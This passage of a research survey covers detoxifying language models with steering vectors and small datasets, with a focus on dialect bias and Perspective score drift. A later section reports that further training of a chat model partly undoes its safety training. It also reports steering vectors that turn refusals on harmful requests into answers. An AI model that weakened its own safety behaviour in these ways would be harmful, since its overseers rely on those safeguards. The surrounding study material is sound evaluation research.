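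They also used tweets in both dialects as prompts. The human score below is the average share of raters who called a continuation toxic.

| Model | Prompts | TP, Perspective | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | African American English | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered | mainstream English | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | African American English | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Strictest filter | mainstream English | 0.14 | 0.04 |

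Perspective detected more toxicity in continuations of the dialect prompts, both before and after filtering, but human raters found no clear difference. The 100 continuations in each row may be too few to show a small difference. Still, the table suggests that much of the apparent gap is classifier error and that filtering reduces toxicity for both dialects. If so, the harm is in what the model can no longer write or understand.

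Welbl and colleagues argue that less biased classifiers may avoid this trade-off. Xu and colleagues also propose better labelling, but warn that existing ways of removing bias from a trained model are far from perfect.

### Why perplexity can miss the harm

Suppose steering makes every text about some group 100 times less likely. If a text x has n tokens and its original probability was p(x), its new probability is 0.01 · p(x). The average loss per token rises by

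−ln(0.01) / n

For a text of 100 tokens this is 0.046, and perplexity rises by less than 5%. That is within the 5% limit used in some steering experiments, even though the group has almost disappeared from the model's writing. Welbl and colleagues prove a general version for output filters. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token by more than −(ln ε)/n, where n is the number of tokens. A small gap in perplexity between groups is therefore not evidence of fairness, though a large one is evidence of bias.

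### How the errors get into a small dataset

Xu and colleagues describe two ways in which harmless speech becomes associated with toxicity. Raters who don't know African American English mistake it for rudeness. Many insults also target minorities, so the names of these groups appear more often in toxic comments than in others. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity. An early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, according to an evaluation published by its developer, Jigsaw, and cited by Hartmann and colleagues.

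A steering vector can pick up the same association. Let d be the average change in activation from mainstream to African American English. Suppose raters' mistakes leave 30% of the toxic examples in the dialect but only 10% of the clean ones. The mean difference then contains

(0.10 − 0.30) · d = −0.2d

so the vector pushes the model away from the dialect as well as from toxicity.

Chance can also unbalance very small sets. If the true share is 10% on both sides and each side has 32 comments, the two observed shares will typically differ by about 7.5 percentage points. But someone who knows the dialect can read every sentence in a set this small and correct the balance.

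Rewriting each toxic sentence solves the problem only if the rewrite keeps the dialect, which language models may not do reliably. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-trained models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given the opening of a tweet in African American English, all six assigned lower perplexity to a mainstream continuation than to one in the dialect. When asked for a respectful rewrite, such a model could easily change the grammar along with the insult, and every pair would then differ in dialect as well as toxicity.

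The size of this effect on existing vectors is unknown. DeStein's toxic examples for GPT-2 came from the model itself and probably included little dialect. Vectors made from real comments or tweets are more likely to be affected.

### Newer evidence and a possible remedy

Steering can also move a model towards a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* computes a mean-difference vector from 7,000 pairs of tweets and adds it at four layers. The models chose between a continuation in African American English and one in mainstream English. Steering raised the share of dialect choices by 18 to 24 percentage points when the context was in the dialect, and changed it by less than three points when the context was in mainstream English. Three native speakers, who did not know which text was steered, judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of 200 cases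 and the original better in 10%.

Without steering, Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63% of the time in the paper's initial audit but 43% in the steering test. Steering raised the latter to 61%, still below the audit figure. The paper warns that the two parts used different subsets of the tweets, but 20 points is a large gap for subsets of one collection and needs explaining. The human ratings are better evidence that the vector works.

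This did not test toxicity, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether a small-data detoxifier harms dialect speakers. Such a test would be fairly easy to run because the same project released 17,479 tweets with mainstream translations. A researcher could measure perplexity on both versions before and after steering, and compute the cosine between a toxicity vector and the dialect vector. A strongly negative cosine would mean that steering away from toxicity also steers away from the dialect.

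Replacing toxicity classifiers with reward models would not necessarily remove the bias. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of better and worse answers. On average, the models picked the better answer four percentage points less often after a program had translated the pairs into African American English.

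However, speakers of the dialect had rated such translations only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been reacting partly to odd English. On pairs of texts written by people, nine of the models scored the African American English version significantly higher, and six scored the mainstream version significantly higher. The evidence that the models generally disfavor the dialect is therefore weaker than it appears from the translated texts.

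Safety training doesn't always increase differences between dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and finds that the one without safeguards changed its style more in response to African American English. The experiment tested how the models answer questions, so it doesn't contradict the findings on detoxification, but it suggests that safety measures don't all have the same side effect.

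### When one classifier chooses the data and grades the result

If a toxicity classifier helps train a method and also scores its output, the method can appear to reduce toxicity when it only avoids harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose the classifier flags 50 of 1,000 continuations, of which 20 are toxic and 30 are harmless sentences that mention gay people. Removing only the 30 harmless sentences would lower the measured toxicity from 5% to 2%.

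In 2021 experiments, Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, most of these were false alarms. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% of the continuations scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further reductions in the score might have removed more harmless text than toxic text.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and found 29 that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on people's ratings of Jigsaw's comments, not on Perspective's labels as the review says. But Jigsaw built Perspective from the same kind of ratings, so a group that raters misjudged could be disadvantaged in both the training and the test.

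Using a second classifier is only a partial check. Lu and colleagues scored the LLaMA2-7B results in the UniDetox paper with both Detoxify and Perspective:

| Method | TP, Detoxify | TP, Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| LM-Steer | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| DExperts without an expert | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 0.29 | 0.14 |

LM-Steer reduced toxicity by a fifth when measured with Detoxify but by more than half when measured with Perspective, which also ranked it above DExperts. UniDetox did best on both classifiers, so that result is more reliable. But both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data, so they could be making the same mistake.

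### Scores that changed over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, so the same text could get different scores in different years. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts had become non-toxic, while only 232 had become toxic.

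The changes affected published comparisons. The HELM benchmark included 37 language models tested at different times, and rescoring their output changed 24 positions in its ranking from the smallest share of toxic text to the largest. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

The detoxification method UDDIA is an even clearer example. Its published EMT on non-toxic prompts was 0.332, but the same continuations scored 0.236 a few months later. Compared with the 0.314 that Liu and colleagues published for DExperts, UDDIA looks slightly worse at its original score and much better at its new one. This supports the suspicion that copying old baseline figures makes newer methods look better than they are. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, most kept their rank, but UDDIA dropped.

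Jigsaw had told users that it could not announce every update and that scores might change. Retraining was meant to correct weaknesses and biases, so the newer scores may well be more accurate, but researchers can't compare them with the old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text with the date it was scored, and rescoring older text before making any comparison.

### What replaces Perspective

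As of early December 2026, researchers have less than a month to follow that advice with Perspective before it closes. The deadline for new access requests was February 2026, and Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These preserve a record of how it scored existing collections, but they can't provide a score for a new continuation. The main alternatives all have drawbacks:

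- **Detoxify** can be downloaded and kept unchanged. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the intent.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and uses 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it, so it has the same weakness as Perspective.
- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are downloadable models that take a written policy as part of their input. This makes the definition of harm explicit, but two teams with different policies will get scores that don't match.

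Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open models with fixed versions and calibrated scores. They add that Jigsaw published more about Perspective's faults than other companies have about their own tools, so Perspective's long list of known problems doesn't prove it was worse than its competitors.

Small-data methods therefore need a labelled test set as well as a training set. The test set should include harmless sentences in the relevant dialects and harmless mentions of the groups that insults often target.

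### Polite prejudice and other kinds of harm

Most toxicity classifiers are better at detecting rude words than hostile ideas. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate and often flags people who quote or answer hateful remarks. UniDetox worked on ToxiGen's prompts and LinEAS on the TET prompts, but classifiers scored the continuations both times, so some politely worded prejudice may remain.

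Small datasets can also influence what a model writes about. Lu and colleagues ran a political bias classifier on the UniDetox texts. It labelled 45% of them left-leaning and 30% right-leaning, compared with 51% and 23% for ordinary GPT-2 text. They suggest that more balanced text may help detoxification, but they did not vary political content separately, so the shift could equally be a side effect.

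Steering vectors also work on some harms beyond insults. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) computed a separate vector for each category of harmful request, using about 1,500 examples per category. They wanted the model to give a safe and relevant answer instead of refusing. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was safe and a reward model to rate its coherence on a scale of roughly 0 to 4.

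| Base model | Category | Unsafe answers (%) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Hate speech | 56.7 → 32.0 | 2.28 → 2.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | Terrorism and organised crime | 82.7 → 48.0 | 2.29 → 2.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hate speech | 61.3 → 2.9 | 2.34 → 2.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | Terrorism and organised crime | 85.3 → 3.3 | 2.53 → 1.99 |

The method transferred well between topics but not between models. Unsafe answers almost disappeared on Llama 3 8B, but Llama 2 7B still gave many. Coherence fell in every case, and an incoherent answer can count as safe because it contains nothing usable.

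### Other languages

RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen and TET are all in English, so good results on them are little evidence that steering reduces toxicity in German or Hindi. A steering vector might transfer if a multilingual model represents insults similarly across languages. But the words and targets of abuse vary between languages, and the experiments with vectors trained on a few dozen English sentences did not test them in other languages.

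Scoring is a serious obstacle to testing the method in other languages. In one example that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With a cutoff of 0.5, a model could use the Hindi word in every sentence and still have a TP of zero. Perspective erred in the opposite direction with German, rating it as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A test in another language would therefore need people or a reliable classifier to judge the output, as well as translated training sentences.

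Training data is less of a problem for some languages. Existing collections of German and Hindi rewrites each contain far more pairs than DeStein used in English, though they mainly cover vulgar wording.

### Chat models and larger models

Most of the experiments used base models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Chat models pose a different problem because their developers have already trained them to avoid toxic output, and further training can partly undo that.

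UniDetox did this to LLaMA2-7B-Chat at the lower learning rate. TP for the groups in its toxic data rose from 0.39 to 0.44. Lu and colleagues repeated this setting with a looser rule for excluding unlikely tokens and got 0.44 again, so the increase is probably not a fluke. The results for people with disabilities, a group missing from that data, show the same pattern:

| Training of LLaMA2-7B-Chat | TP, people with disabilities | MMLU (%) | Dist-3 |
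|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 43.4 | 0.42 |
| Plain GPT-2 text | 0.33 | 39.5 | 0.43 |
| UniDetox, lower rate | 0.30 | 34.6 | 0.41 |
| UniDetox, higher rate | 0.13 | 36.3 | 0.24 |

Plain GPT-2 text made the chat model more toxic, which suggests that the UniDetox texts, also generated by GPT-2, trained it to write like an older model with no safety training. At the lower rate, this effect apparently outweighed the benefit of selecting the texts. At the higher rate, toxicity halved, but the model lost seven points on MMLU and repeated itself much more. The paper describes UniDetox as applicable to any language model, but these results significantly limit that claim.

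Methods that don't make the chat model imitate GPT-2 did less damage. LM-Steer, task arithmetic and DExperts without an expert left TP for the same group between 0.16 and 0.25 and hardly changed MMLU. Putting a safety instruction before each prompt left TP at 0.26 or 0.27 and made the text more repetitive, so instructing this chat model worked no better, at least for this group.

When steering a chat model, keeping it helpful can matter more than reducing toxicity. Ghosh and colleagues say that safety is not a major concern for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and that keeping it helpful under steering is harder than with the base version.

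Some evidence comes from larger models. DetoxiGen worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and fine-tuning on 80 answers improved the largest version of GPT-3. The dialect vectors in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* worked on instruction-trained models of up to 70 billion parameters and changed scores on knowledge and mathematics tests by at most 2.5 points. Mean-difference steering can therefore work at that size, though this experiment used 7,000 pairs and did not try to reduce toxicity.

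A test on a well-trained chat model also needs many more continuations. Detecting a drop in the toxicity rate from 4% to 2% would take about 1,100 continuations with steering and 1,100 without. Detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.1% with equal reliability would take about 23,500 of each. Toxic prompts make the test more practical, because even the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B often continued them with toxic text.
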